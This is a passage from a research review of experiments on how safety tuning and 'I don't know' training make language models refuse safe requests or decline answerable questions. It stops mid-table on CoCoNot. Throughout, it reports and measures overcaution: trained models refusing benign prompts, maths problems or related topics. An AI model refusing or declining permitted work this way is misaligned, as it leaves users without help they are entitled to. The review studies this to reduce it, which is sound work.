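Shuffling the two datasets together kept over-refusal about as low as putting safety tuning last, which suggests that contrast examples protect against over-refusal as long as training still includes them at the end. But Llama gave fewer correct trivia answers than under any other treatment, and so did Gemma. Its accuracy when answering was only 73%, so the extra declining was no longer selective. These results concern two datasets from unrelated projects and may not apply to training on a single dataset with several categories of noncompliance.

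### Evidence from inside the models

The main study gives a separate reason to expect spillover. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched questions, each with one unanswerable question, one that a model should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable counterpart to each. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained to separate the safety refusals from their safe counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions did much worse on the safety questions, at 0.58 to 0.63. The same asymmetry appeared in the models without the extra training, in both training orders and in two newer models, so the extra training didn't create it. In Llama, knowledge tuning raised declining on safe XSTest prompts by 33 points,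 while safety tuning raised declining on TriviaQA by 15. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but these results don't show that safety tuning has the larger effect on the other kind of declining, which the probe results might lead one to expect.

Probes can show that a model contains information, but not that it uses the information to decide. To test this, Son and colleagues artificially added each signal while a model read questions it would normally answer. Adding either the safety signal or the knowledge signal made the models decline more, strongly in Llama and only weakly in Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that strengthening any of a wider range of refusal-related signals also made a model decline more often, even on benign prompts, and that the choice of signal mostly affected how the model worded its reply. Training that strengthened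 such a signal on all requests would therefore produce spillover. Neither experiment tests whether fine-tuning does this, and the opposite movements on XSTest and TriviaQA suggest that training on FalseReject did not.

### How far to trust the figures

In Son and colleagues' experiment, the untouched Llama refused only 21.4% of AdvBench prompts and the untouched Qwen only 12.3%. These rates are implausibly low. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found that Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 0.16%. The audit's prompts may differ from AdvBench, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap between under 1% compliance and about 80%. The low AdvBench rate is also hard to square with Son and colleagues' own finding that the same Llama declined every unsafe XSTest prompt.

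The published judge prompt can't explain the low baseline refusal rate on AdvBench, since its crude two-way split should push that rate up. The models may have received the AdvBench instructions in an unusual format, or Son and colleagues may have scored the responses by a stricter rule that they don't describe. Until someone explains the baseline, the large gains on AdvBench after training are weak evidence of real safety improvements.

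This problem mostly doesn't affect the factual results, which come from a different judge prompt. It matters more for the XSTest results, which use the same judge prompt as AdvBench. The XSTest baselines also disagree with other measurements. In the FalseReject paper, Zhang and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refused 8.8% of XSTest prompts, about a quarter of the 35.3% that Son and colleagues report. That 35.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of prompts, and neither do five of the other 17 rates for safe prompts. Those five all fall on exactly half a prompt, which would make sense if each were an average of two runs, but Son and colleagues don't mention a second run. Llama's six rates all correspond to whole numbers, so its XSTest results are the safest of the three models' to rely on, although its three shares for Natural Questions after knowledge tuning add up to 102%.

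The factual baselines also depend on how the prompt was worded, which the paper doesn't report. In the CRaFT tests, Llama-3-8B without further training declined no TriviaQA questions under a plain prompt and 25% when the prompt invited it to say "I don't know". That difference is larger than the 15-point rise after safety tuning. Son and colleagues presumably used the same wording throughout, in which case the before-and-after comparison is fair. But if their prompt invited abstention, the rise could be much smaller under one that didn't.

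They also report no control copies trained on ordinary data, so some of Llama's 14.6-point loss in correct answers after safety tuning may have nothing to do with safety. In the CRaFT tests, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with their normal answers, and no "I don't know" replies, cut its correct answers on Natural Questions from 31.1% to 21.0% under the same prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to explain the rise in declining, because in the CRaFT tests the rate of declining stayed at about 30% on Natural Questions and fell on TriviaQA.

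These results all come from one preprint, which reports a single figure for each model version and no spread between repeated training runs. Safety tuning raised declining on factual questions in three models on two datasets, so chance variation in one run is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, though its size could still vary a lot. Knowledge tuning raised declining on safe prompts in two of three models.

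Son and colleagues tried only one method for each kind of declining, which further limits their conclusions. FalseReject contains few or no refusals, so training on it may affect trivia answers differently from training on the usual harmful requests paired with refusals. CRaFT trains on four "I don't know" replies for every answer and includes no safe requests that sound alarming. A knowledge-tuning method with a more even ratio of these replies to answers, or with some ordinary requests mixed in, might raise over-refusal much less.

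## Experiments that teach a model to say it does not know

In the experiment by Son and colleagues, knowledge tuning made two of the models decline far more safe XSTest prompts, but four out of five of its training examples were "I don't know" replies. A developer could use far fewer, as Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) did in *Refusal Tokens*. They mixed a small number of such replies into ordinary training data. All of these replies concerned one type of unanswerable question, which let them check whether the model began to decline other types too.

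### Declining questions about recent news

Jain and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with almost no refusals. They added as many as about 2,000 questions that depended on the current date or on events after the model's training data ended. A larger Llama model wrote these questions from newspaper articles, along with short replies explaining why it couldn't answer. One question was about Australia's unemployment rate "last month".

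The test combined 200 new questions of this type with TriviaQA questions and with CoCoNot questions of other types that a model should decline. Without the added examples, the model declined almost no TriviaQA questions and about 40% of the CoCoNot ones. With all 2,000, it declined about 15% of the TriviaQA questions and about 50% of the CoCoNot ones. Jain and colleagues also tried smaller numbers, and 200 added examples were enough to raise both rates.

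Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so 2,000 declines make up less than 4% of the mixture. By the earlier training-loss calculation, a model that learned nothing about which questions to decline would minimize its loss by declining about 4% of all requests. The model declined 15% of TriviaQA questions, which suggests that it learned a rule that covers trivia more than other requests. This is plausible because trivia and news questions both ask for a specific fact about named people, places or events, while many Alpaca tasks ask for something else, such as rewriting a sentence. Jain and colleagues report only how many questions the model declined, so it isn't clear how much of the 15% is over-abstention.

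The rise on CoCoNot is partly desirable, because a model should decline every CoCoNot question in this test. Some leave out essential information, some rest on a false premise, and others ask for something a text model can't do. If practice on news questions helps a model recognise these problems, it has learned something useful. But the test has no answerable versions of the same questions, so a model that had only become more inclined to decline would improve just as much. The TriviaQA result suggests that this general inclination explains at least part of the rise.

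CoCoNot also includes harmful requests, so some of the rise could be spillover into safety refusal. Jain and colleagues give one figure for all categories together, which doesn't show whether the model declined more harmful requests. They also didn't test these models on safe requests that sound harmful. They ran that test, XSTest, only on models trained on CoCoNot's own data, which also teaches safety refusal.

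### How contrast examples stopped the spread

Jain and colleagues then added one contrast example for each decline, a question about events from 1990 to 2020 with the full date given where possible. With these in the mixture, the model declined no more TriviaQA or CoCoNot questions than it had without any added data. The contrast examples therefore prevented the over-abstention, but they also removed any useful part of the CoCoNot rise.

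Every run with contrast examples also trained the model to begin its reply with a marker showing whether it was declining or answering. The comparison runs had the marker too, so it can't explain the difference. On its own, the marker limited the spread when there were few declines but helped less as their number grew. Contrast examples might work less well without the marker.

A bigger concern is that the larger model wrote the answers in the contrast examples under instructions to make up information if necessary and not to admit it. Training on such answers could teach a model to answer any specific question, even when it doesn't know the answer. The model would then still decline almost no TriviaQA questions, but it would get more of them wrong. Jain and colleagues don't report how many of its TriviaQA answers were right. Contrast examples with correct answers to dated questions or ordinary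 trivia might prevent the spread without this risk, but Jain and colleagues didn't test them.

The stage of training also matters. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned on UltraChat, a larger set of conversations, adding 2,000 examples of declining to answer raised the share of news questions the model declined from 12.1% to 66.8%. When they added the examples during preference training instead, the share reached only 21.6%. They don't report TriviaQA results for this comparison.

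### Over-abstention in *Alignment for Honesty*

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used more abstention data but found little change outside factual questions. They trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool, half of which the model had answered correctly. They sampled ten answers to each question. In their simplest method, if all ten were wrong, they trained the model to reply "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question". Otherwise, they trained it on one of its own correct answers.

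Two other methods made more use of the ten samples. One added a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" to the correct answers, depending on how often the model had been right. The other replaced each wrong sample with the apology and trained on all ten, so a question the model got right seven times in ten appeared with seven correct answers and three apologies.

Yang and colleagues measured over-abstention question by question:

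over-abstention = questions right before training and declined after ÷ questions right before training

This measures over-abstention in the strict sense. A control copy was also trained on the same 8,000 questions without apologies, and it never declined to answer a question it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on trivia therefore doesn't cause over-abstention by itself.

The wording of the prompt matters too. The abstention-trained models received a prompt that invited them to admit ignorance, both in training and when answering factual questions. The fairest comparison is therefore with the untrained model under the same prompt:

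| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (unambiguous) | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Apologies for unknown questions | 9.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Confidence in words | 10.7% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| All ten samples | 15.9% | 24.4% | 9.4% |

Compared with the prompt alone, training changed over-abstention by at most about 3 points on TriviaQA but increased it by 5 to 19 points on the Natural Questions subset. Over-abstention also rose on the easy questions, which the model had written itself and answered correctly. Testing on the same source as the training data can therefore make knowledge tuning look safer than it is.

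Model size also affects the comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the prompt alone caused 36.6% over-abstention on TriviaQA, and training with confidence phrases reduced it to 11.4%. Developers can also adjust how cautious the training is by changing how many sampled answers must be correct for a question to count as known. Yang and colleagues found that raising this threshold made the model abstain more, including on questions it had answered correctly. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* reports the same trade-off.

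A small number of examples had a large effect on multiple-choice questions. After training on all ten samples from TriviaQA, the model declined only 4.2% of the MMLU questions it had originally answered correctly. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised this to 44.6%. Much of the increase may be justified, because anyone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy of 47.2% gives

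*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.472, so *k* ≈ 0.30.

On that assumption, about 37% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A perfectly honest model would decline to answer those questions, and the strict measure would count each case as over-abstention.

### Did it make the model refuse safe requests?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the training made Llama 2 less helpful by giving it 1,320 requests for things like summaries, code, creative writing and advice. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average was 8.62 for the original model, 8.61 after training with confidence phrases and 8.56 after training on all ten samples. The average would have fallen much more if the model had started refusing many ordinary requests. A fall of 0.06 would equal about ten new refusals if each scored 1 and nothing else changed.

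However, the helpfulness test left out the invitation to admit ignorance that every training example had included. The models may have learned to abstain mainly when they saw that invitation. A developer who trains without a special prompt, or who puts a similar invitation in a system prompt, might find that the model declines more often.

The harmlessness test used 700 prompts that can draw out harmful replies, and GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or controversial. The original model gave 666 safe and 34 controversial replies, while the two trained models gave 662 and 669 safe ones. No model gave an unsafe reply. These results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the training had almost no effect on harmlessness, but they don't measure over-refusal. The test contains no safe counterparts to the harmful prompts, so a model that refused every prompt could still get a perfect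 score.

Neither test therefore shows whether the models became more likely to refuse safe requests that sound harmful. The trained apology closely resembles the wording of a safety refusal, so if shared wording causes spillover, these models would have been good candidates for XSTest. The helpfulness result also comes from a 2023 model, and Yang and colleagues report it only for the 13B version.

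### When a model learns to avoid a topic

Declining can also spread between topics when neither harm nor missing knowledge is involved. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) introduced SELECT, a test built from 394 harmless concepts, such as "rivers", arranged in a tree with broader concepts above narrower ones. For each concept, the researchers tried to make a model decline all questions about it. A model that has learned to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

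Vasisht and colleagues tested fine-tuning on four models. For each concept, the training set had 320 replies that declined and 1,600 normal answers to questions outside that branch of the tree. They also tried adding preference training afterward:

| Model | Topic declined: fine-tuning | Related topics declined: fine-tuning | Topic declined: with preferences | Related topics declined: with preferences |
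|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 86.4% | 29.3% | 74.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90.4% | 41.1% | 49.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 30.4% | 70.2% | 24.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 22.3% | 58.7% | 9.7% |

The related topics are sibling concepts, such as oceans, and broader concepts. Fine-tuning made the models decline 22% to 41% of questions on these topics, even though the training set had five normal answers for every decline. When the target was a combination of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks, the models declined more than half of the related questions on average. Preference training made the models decline fewer questions on related topics, but also fewer on the target topic.

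The number of normal answers can't be the whole explanation, because one per decline was enough for Jain and colleagues. Their contrast examples closely resembled the questions to be declined, whereas the normal answers in SELECT came from anywhere outside the branch. For a model learning to avoid the topic of rivers, many of those answers would have been about unrelated things. Declines also made up a sixth of the training data in SELECT, compared with less than 4% in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

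Some of the measured spread may not be real over-abstention. A question about bodies of water may reasonably require an answer about rivers. The automatic method for counting declines also wrongly flagged 8.8% of replies in a check against human labels. These problems could account for much of Mistral's 22.3%, but probably not of Gemma's 41.1%.

Declining can spread to related topics even when the model's weights don't change. When Vasisht and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B written instructions and worked examples, it declined 99.4% of questions on the target topic and 76.7% of questions on related topics. GPT-4o, given the same kind of prompt, declined 99.7% of target questions and 5.4% of related ones. SELECT doesn't include completely unrelated questions or safe requests that sound harmful, so it doesn't show whether declining also spreads to safety refusal.

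### "I don't know" unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned particular facts. One method also trains the model to reply "I don't know", but only to questions about those facts. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how this can make a model decline most of the questions it was supposed to keep answering.

Training raises P("I don't know" | *x*) for a question *x* that the model should forget, and much of this increase carries over to a similar question *x*′ that it should still answer. The usual safeguards aim to preserve P(correct answer | *x*′), but they can do so without preventing the carry-over. For example, the correct answer might keep a probability of 0.3 while "I don't know" rises from 0.01 to 0.5 at the expense of other replies, so the model would usually decline to answer. The paper proposes an additional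 training term that protects the correct answer against "I don't know" replies.

This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' success with contrast examples. The results may differ because their model was still learning how to answer questions, so each contrast example could change its behaviour. A model that already gives the right answers learns little from seeing them again.

Many unlearning replies resemble safety refusals. The stock phrases in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) include "I'm unable to provide an answer to that" as well as plain admissions of ignorance. The form of the reply can also affect the result. *R-TOFU* (2025) tested unlearning in models that reason before answering. Training on reasoning that led to uncertainty scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining usefulness, compared with 0.48 for a flat refusal. Neither result shows whether the unlearned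 models are more likely to decline safe requests that sound harmful.

### Newer tests of R-Tuning and related methods

R-Tuning, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, performed poorly in a newer test of over-abstention. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) applied it to Llama 3.2-3B, using the version that keeps the answer and adds an expression of uncertainty. The paper compared it with a new method that samples five answers to each question, marks only the questions the model never answers correctly, and gives more weight in training to questions the model knows well.

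The table shows how often each trained model marked its answers as uncertain. The figures for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy and precision results.

| Questions | R-Tuning: right answers marked | R-Tuning: wrong answers marked | New method: right answers marked | New method: wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medical) | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
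| SciQ (science) | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

R-Tuning made the model mark between 44% and 75% of its correct answers as uncertain. The new method greatly reduced this, but it also left many more wrong answers unmarked. On the science questions, the model marked only 22% of its mistakes. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from marking fewer answers overall, although the new method also separates right from wrong answers somewhat better. Since the model still gives its answer under both methods, a user loses less when a correct answer is marked as uncertain than when the model only says "I don't know".

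*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that decline outright, both trained with a method called Trust-Align, in a setting where they could use retrieved documents and their own knowledge. The training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the trained models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%.

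The published counts imply about 700 answerable questions. The smaller model declined 395 of them. Its untrained version had answered 43.2% of those correctly, which is about 171 questions, or half of all its correct answers. The same calculation gives 52% for the larger model. Over-abstention was far higher than the 10% to 16% that Yang and colleagues found on TriviaQA. However, Trust-Align was designed for different tasks, so *DeclineCraft* measures how well its training carries over to a new setting.

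These newer studies show that over-abstention on factual questions remains a problem, but they provide much less evidence about over-refusal. *KARL* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that supervised abstention training often makes models refuse "benign questions", though "benign" may simply mean answerable there. XSTest results for R-Tuning's successors are rare, and the main ones are Son and colleagues' for CRaFT. The models they tested, like the Llama 3.2 model in the newer R-Tuning test, date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the size of any spillover in current frontier models is unknown.

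## Experiments that vary the safety training data

Researchers have also studied the other direction, from safety data to unwanted refusals, by varying the data and counting how many safe prompts the model then refuses. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The safety examples began as questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote these as instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals. The researchers trained base LLaMA and Falcon models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set.

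Training with 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make replies much less harmful. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Annotators often preferred the XSTest replies of the model trained without safety data to those of the models trained with 500 or 2,000 safety examples. The early XSTest had five types of prompt, with questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", but none of the three factual types in the final version.

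Safety examples made up only 9% of the largest mixture. The model trained on it mishandled over half of the alarming-sounding prompts but still responded to general instructions, so it had learned a rule that applies to safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Harmless phrases in harmful requests

One explanation is that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user asking for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers and endorse a product. Only the deception is objectionable, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal. The model may learn to refuse requests that contain "can you help me", ask for a video, or involve a product endorsement. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

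GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrote the request so that only those remained. A rewrite was kept only if GPT-4o did not refuse it. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then paraphrased each rewrite at three levels, from a close paraphrase to one that could drop any detail.

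The main test used a version of Llama 3 that refused very little to begin with. The training objective was

loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to safe requests).

When trained on refusals alone (α = 1), the model refused every rewrite and 96% of the loosest paraphrases, close to the blanket refusal that the earlier training-loss calculation predicts. With α = 0.2, it refused 71% of the rewrites and 45% of the loosest paraphrases, up from 4% and 2% before training. It refused less often as the wording moved further from the training requests. This fits a model that refuses in response to trigger phrases, but a model that had become more likely to refuse requests on certain topics would behave in much the same way.

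Xue and colleagues then used the rewrites as contrast examples. They compared about 22,000 safe training examples from Alpaca with 248 safe examples built from the rewrites. The table gives the share of safe requests that the Llama 3 model refused.

| Safe requests | Before training | Refusals + Alpaca | Refusals + matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
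| Benign half of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |

The 248 matched examples did far better than the 22,000 general ones but left the model somewhat less safe. On SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, the model complied with 8.0% after training on the matched examples and 1.4% after training on Alpaca. According to the paper's text, the matched examples brought refusals of safe requests below the baseline, but every rate in the last column is higher than before training.

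The two sets differ in size and source as well as in how closely they resemble the harmful requests. A further test helps separate these factors. When Xue and colleagues built the safe data from paraphrases that could drop one detail, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the loosest paraphrases, they reached 60.3%, about as high as with Alpaca, so closeness to the harmful requests seems to matter more than quantity. Still, a 33-point rise is surprisingly large for such a small edit, which in the filing-cabinet example removed only the word "legally". Xue and colleagues report no repeated runs.

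Trigger phrases can't easily explain why a model would refuse nearly all school maths problems even after training on 22,000 ordinary answers, since few maths problems mention fake testimonials or filing cabinets. Perhaps the model learned to recognise the distinctive style of Alpaca instructions instead of harm. It could then fit the training data by answering anything in that style and refusing everything else. Matched examples would prevent this shortcut because they differ from the harmful requests only in intent. The contrast examples that stopped the spread in Jain and colleagues' experiment were similarly close matches.

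The relative weight of the refusals may matter too. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data with up to 2,000 safety examples, and their models still responded to general instructions. The results tables in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* don't give the value of α for the Alpaca comparison, so a heavy weight on refusals could explain some of the difference.

### How the refusal is worded

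The replies in safety data matter as much as the requests. A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that") followed by a reason ("Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences"). To separate the two, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data and had a Llama model edit the replies into three forms: the statement alone, the reason alone, or the statement then the reason. They trained four base models on each version mixed with 1,024 Alpaca examples, and later repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples.

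The table gives the share of safe prompts answered, so higher is better. The first figure in each cell is for XSTest's safe prompts, and the second is for OKTest, a set of 300 safe prompts that GPT-4 wrote to include alarming words.

| Model and form of refusal | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement | 48% / 44% | 32% / 32% | 24% / 26% | 16% / 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 39% / 41% | 37% / 37% | 36% / 36% | 35% / 33% |
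| Llama-3.1-8B, reason | 71% / 60% | 75% / 68% | 71% / 64% | 70% / 62% |
| Mistral-7B, statement | 56% / 53% | 48% / 46% | 43% / 48% | 41% / 45% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 49% / 55% | 48% / 55% | 47% / 55% | 43% / 53% |
| Mistral-7B, reason | 75% / 77% | 71% / 71% | 71% / 67% | 68% / 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statement | 50% / 56% | 40% / 39% | 42% / 42% | 40% / 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, both | 44% / 51% | 34% / 39% | 43% / 45% | 42% / 43% |
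| Gemma-2-9B, reason | 68% / 69% | 68% / 66% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, statement | 31% / 51% | 28% / 44% | 24% / 26% | 20% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 37% / 55% | 39% / 53% | 36% / 47% | 34% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reason | 65% / 76% | 66% / 73% | 55% / 61% | 54% / 58% |

With 256 examples, removing the statement and keeping the reason increased the share of XSTest prompts that the models answered by 24 to 32 percentage points. The number of examples mattered less. When examples had both parts, as is usual, using eight times as many lowered that share by only 2 to 6 points, even though safety data grew from a fifth of the training mixture to two-thirds. Adding examples had the largest effect when they contained only the statement, especially in Llama. The statement-only results for Llama and Qwen at 1,024 examples are identical on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

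The models trained on reasons alone remained fairly safe. With 256 examples, they complied with 0% to 4% of AdvBench requests and 3% to 6% of requests in a second harmful set, compared with 0% to 3% for models trained on both parts. A single sentence of the reason, about as long as a bare statement, worked about as well as the full reason, so the length of the reply doesn't explain the benefit either.

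Kim and Kim also moved the same statement from the beginning of the reply to the middle. Llama then answered 58% of XSTest prompts instead of 39%, and the other three models improved by 8 to 24 points. Because a statement in the middle of a reply can't set how the reply begins, this is good evidence for the earlier suggestion that an apology, once written, commits the model to refusing.

Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, instead of an apology, also cut XSTest answers, by 11 to 27 points compared with the reason alone. The phrase probably worked as a label for the safety examples, since only they began with it. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained on this version began with the phrase, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous, and recommended a plumber. Replacing the stock statement with 15 differently worded ones improved results for Llama, Mistral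 and Qwen by 6 to 16 points, but not for Gemma. It also raised Mistral's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1% to 10%.

In another test, Kim and Kim added the statement only to replies about requests containing one chosen word, such as "steal". The other replies gave only reasons. All four models then answered fewer safe prompts containing the chosen word, with a drop of 12 to 28 points for "steal". The effect also extended beyond the chosen word. The share of prompts about money that Llama answered fell from 60% to 42%, whichever of the other four words was chosen.

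The scoring may exaggerate the advantage of training on reasons alone. The judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any apology, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the model went on to help. A model trained on apologies is more likely to apologise and then give useful tips. For the Llama model trained on reasons, a more lenient judge raised the share counted as answered from 71% to 81% on XSTest and from 60% to 75% on OKTest. Kim and Kim don't give the lenient scores for models trained on statements, so the gap under that judge is unknown.

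Over-refusal may not depend on phrases in the training requests. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), An, Kim and Kim trained models on 1,000 ordinary replies and 100 to 500 refusals, without the requests that had prompted them. The models still learned to refuse harmful requests, and they refused safe XSTest prompts about as often as models trained on requests and replies together. They could not have learned trigger phrases from requests they never saw, but many of the refusals name what they refuse, such as breaking into someone's house, so the models could have linked refusing to the same words through the replies.

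### Why similar requests move together

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a more general account that doesn't depend on particular phrases. Training on a harmful request *x* changes the model's weights, and those weights also affect its reply to another request *x*′. To a first approximation,

change in P(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*),

where *K* measures how far the same weight changes would alter the first word of the reply to both requests. If *K* is high for a harmful request and a safe one that resembles it, training the model to refuse the first will also make it refuse the second.

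Lu and colleagues estimated *K* during safety tuning on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. *K* between harmful prompts and safe prompts that sound harmful was high throughout, and refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. Ordinary safety tuning therefore seems to preserve a similarity the model already had.

To test whether this similarity causes over-refusal, the researchers added a stage before safety tuning that trained a middle layer of the model to give different internal signals for 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe XSTest prompts. This lowered *K* between the two kinds of prompts, and the models refused fewer safe prompts after the same safety tuning. Because the added stage trained on XSTest prompts, results on other tests are more informative. On a set of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts, the share answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B,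 while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell by only 1 and 2 percentage points, respectively. These results support the claim that the similarity causes over-refusal, though the extra stage could have changed more than *K*.

Adding the same 250 XSTest prompts to the safety tuning data as ordinary contrast examples helped much less. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 34% to 53%, but Llama stayed at 59%. Qwen appeared to refuse 26% of the XSTest prompts it had trained on, although the count came from a filter for refusal words and may be wrong. Xue and colleagues got a large effect from almost the same number of contrast examples. Their examples were rewrites of the harmful training requests and replaced the Alpaca data, while the XSTest prompts came from elsewhere and made up about 1% of the mixture.

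### Whether the models also decline ordinary questions

All of these experiments show over-refusal of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, but none counts how often a model declines ordinary trivia, so the effect on factual abstention remains untested. The general-knowledge scores they report don't measure it either. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA 7B's scores on three question-answering tests were within 0.4 points of the original after 2,000 safety examples. But the software that calculates those scores can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, as Lu and colleagues describe for their own tests. A model scored this way cannot decline, so it could keep a perfect score while refusing the same questions in conversation.

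Kim and Kim scored exact answers but compared the three forms of refusal only with one another, so a loss shared by all three wouldn't show up. There may be such a loss, since their Llama-3.1-8B models scored 47% to 52% on MMLU, while An and colleagues measured 63% for the same base model without tuning and 60% after training on the full Alpaca set. Refusals could account for part of that difference, as could damage from training for ten passes over a small dataset.

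The maths results are the closest thing to a test on plain questions. They show that refusals learned in training can spread far beyond alarming topics, but don't always. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, where a rule rewarded the same Llama 3 model for harmless replies, the model over-refused on 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts but refused none of the maths problems. Results might differ for trivia, because a model often has a real reason to say it doesn't know a fact.

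Refusal can also become more likely before it appears in any reply. Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a list of refusal openings while they trained a small Qwen model. For the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, though the model would still have answered if it always chose the likeliest wording. The list includes openings such as "I cannot", which can also begin a claim of ignorance.

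Safety data can also change the reason a model gives for declining. One of Kim and Kim's models, trained on statements with reasons, replied to the question about the cracked pipe that it was an AI language model and could not physically fix pipes, even though it had trained on refusals of harmful requests. The wording probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the original refusals and often used the phrase "as an AI language model".

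Only Son and colleagues have reported trivia results for models trained on safety data, and the dataset they used, FalseReject, contains few or no refusals. A direct test would use TriviaQA to compare Kim and Kim's models with a copy trained only on Alpaca, and record whether the reason given for each declined question is harm, inability or ignorance.

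## Training sets that mix unsafe, unsupported and unanswerable requests

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one kind of declining at a time. Son and colleagues also shuffled two unrelated datasets together, which kept over-refusal fairly low but made Llama and Gemma answer many fewer trivia questions correctly. In 2024, Brahman and colleagues released CoCoNot, a single dataset that covers several reasons to decline. If a model learns these reasons separately, training on CoCoNot should make it decline more requests of each kind and still answer everything else.

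### What CoCoNot contains

CoCoNot sorts requests into five categories and 26 subcategories. The shares in the table come from 6,526 CoCoNot requests that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used, so the proportions in the training set may differ.

| Category | Reason not to comply | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The answer could do harm | Instructions for an illegal act | 40% |
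| Humanizing | The request treats the model as a person | The model's personal opinion on climate change | 23% |
| Incomplete | The request lacks information or rests on a false premise | When George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man" (H. G. Wells wrote it) | 17% |
| Unsupported | The model lacks the ability or access it needs | A summary of a web page, from a model that can't browse | 16% |
| Indeterminate | Nobody has a settled answer | Whether there is life in other galaxies | 4% |

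The last example is an illustration, and the others follow examples given by Jain and colleagues. Safety is the largest category, but the other four make up 60% of the requests, and most of these call for abstention. Humanizing requests fit that description less well, because a model can write an opinion about climate change and the only problem is presenting it as its own.

The training data has about 10,000 requests paired with replies that decline them, and about 1,000 contrast examples. The test has 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 contrast requests. A model that declines a contrast request may be treating it as harmful (over-refusal) or wrongly claiming that it can't answer. The test counts both as the same error, called wrongful declining below.

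### Adding the refusals, then the contrast examples

Jain and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then repeated the training with parts of CoCoNot added. The table gives the share of test requests that each model declined, as judged by a larger Llama model. The last row shows the results with a marker called a refusal token added, which is explained below.

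| Training data | Safety | Humanizing | Incomplete | Unsupported | Indeterminate | Contrast (count of 379) |
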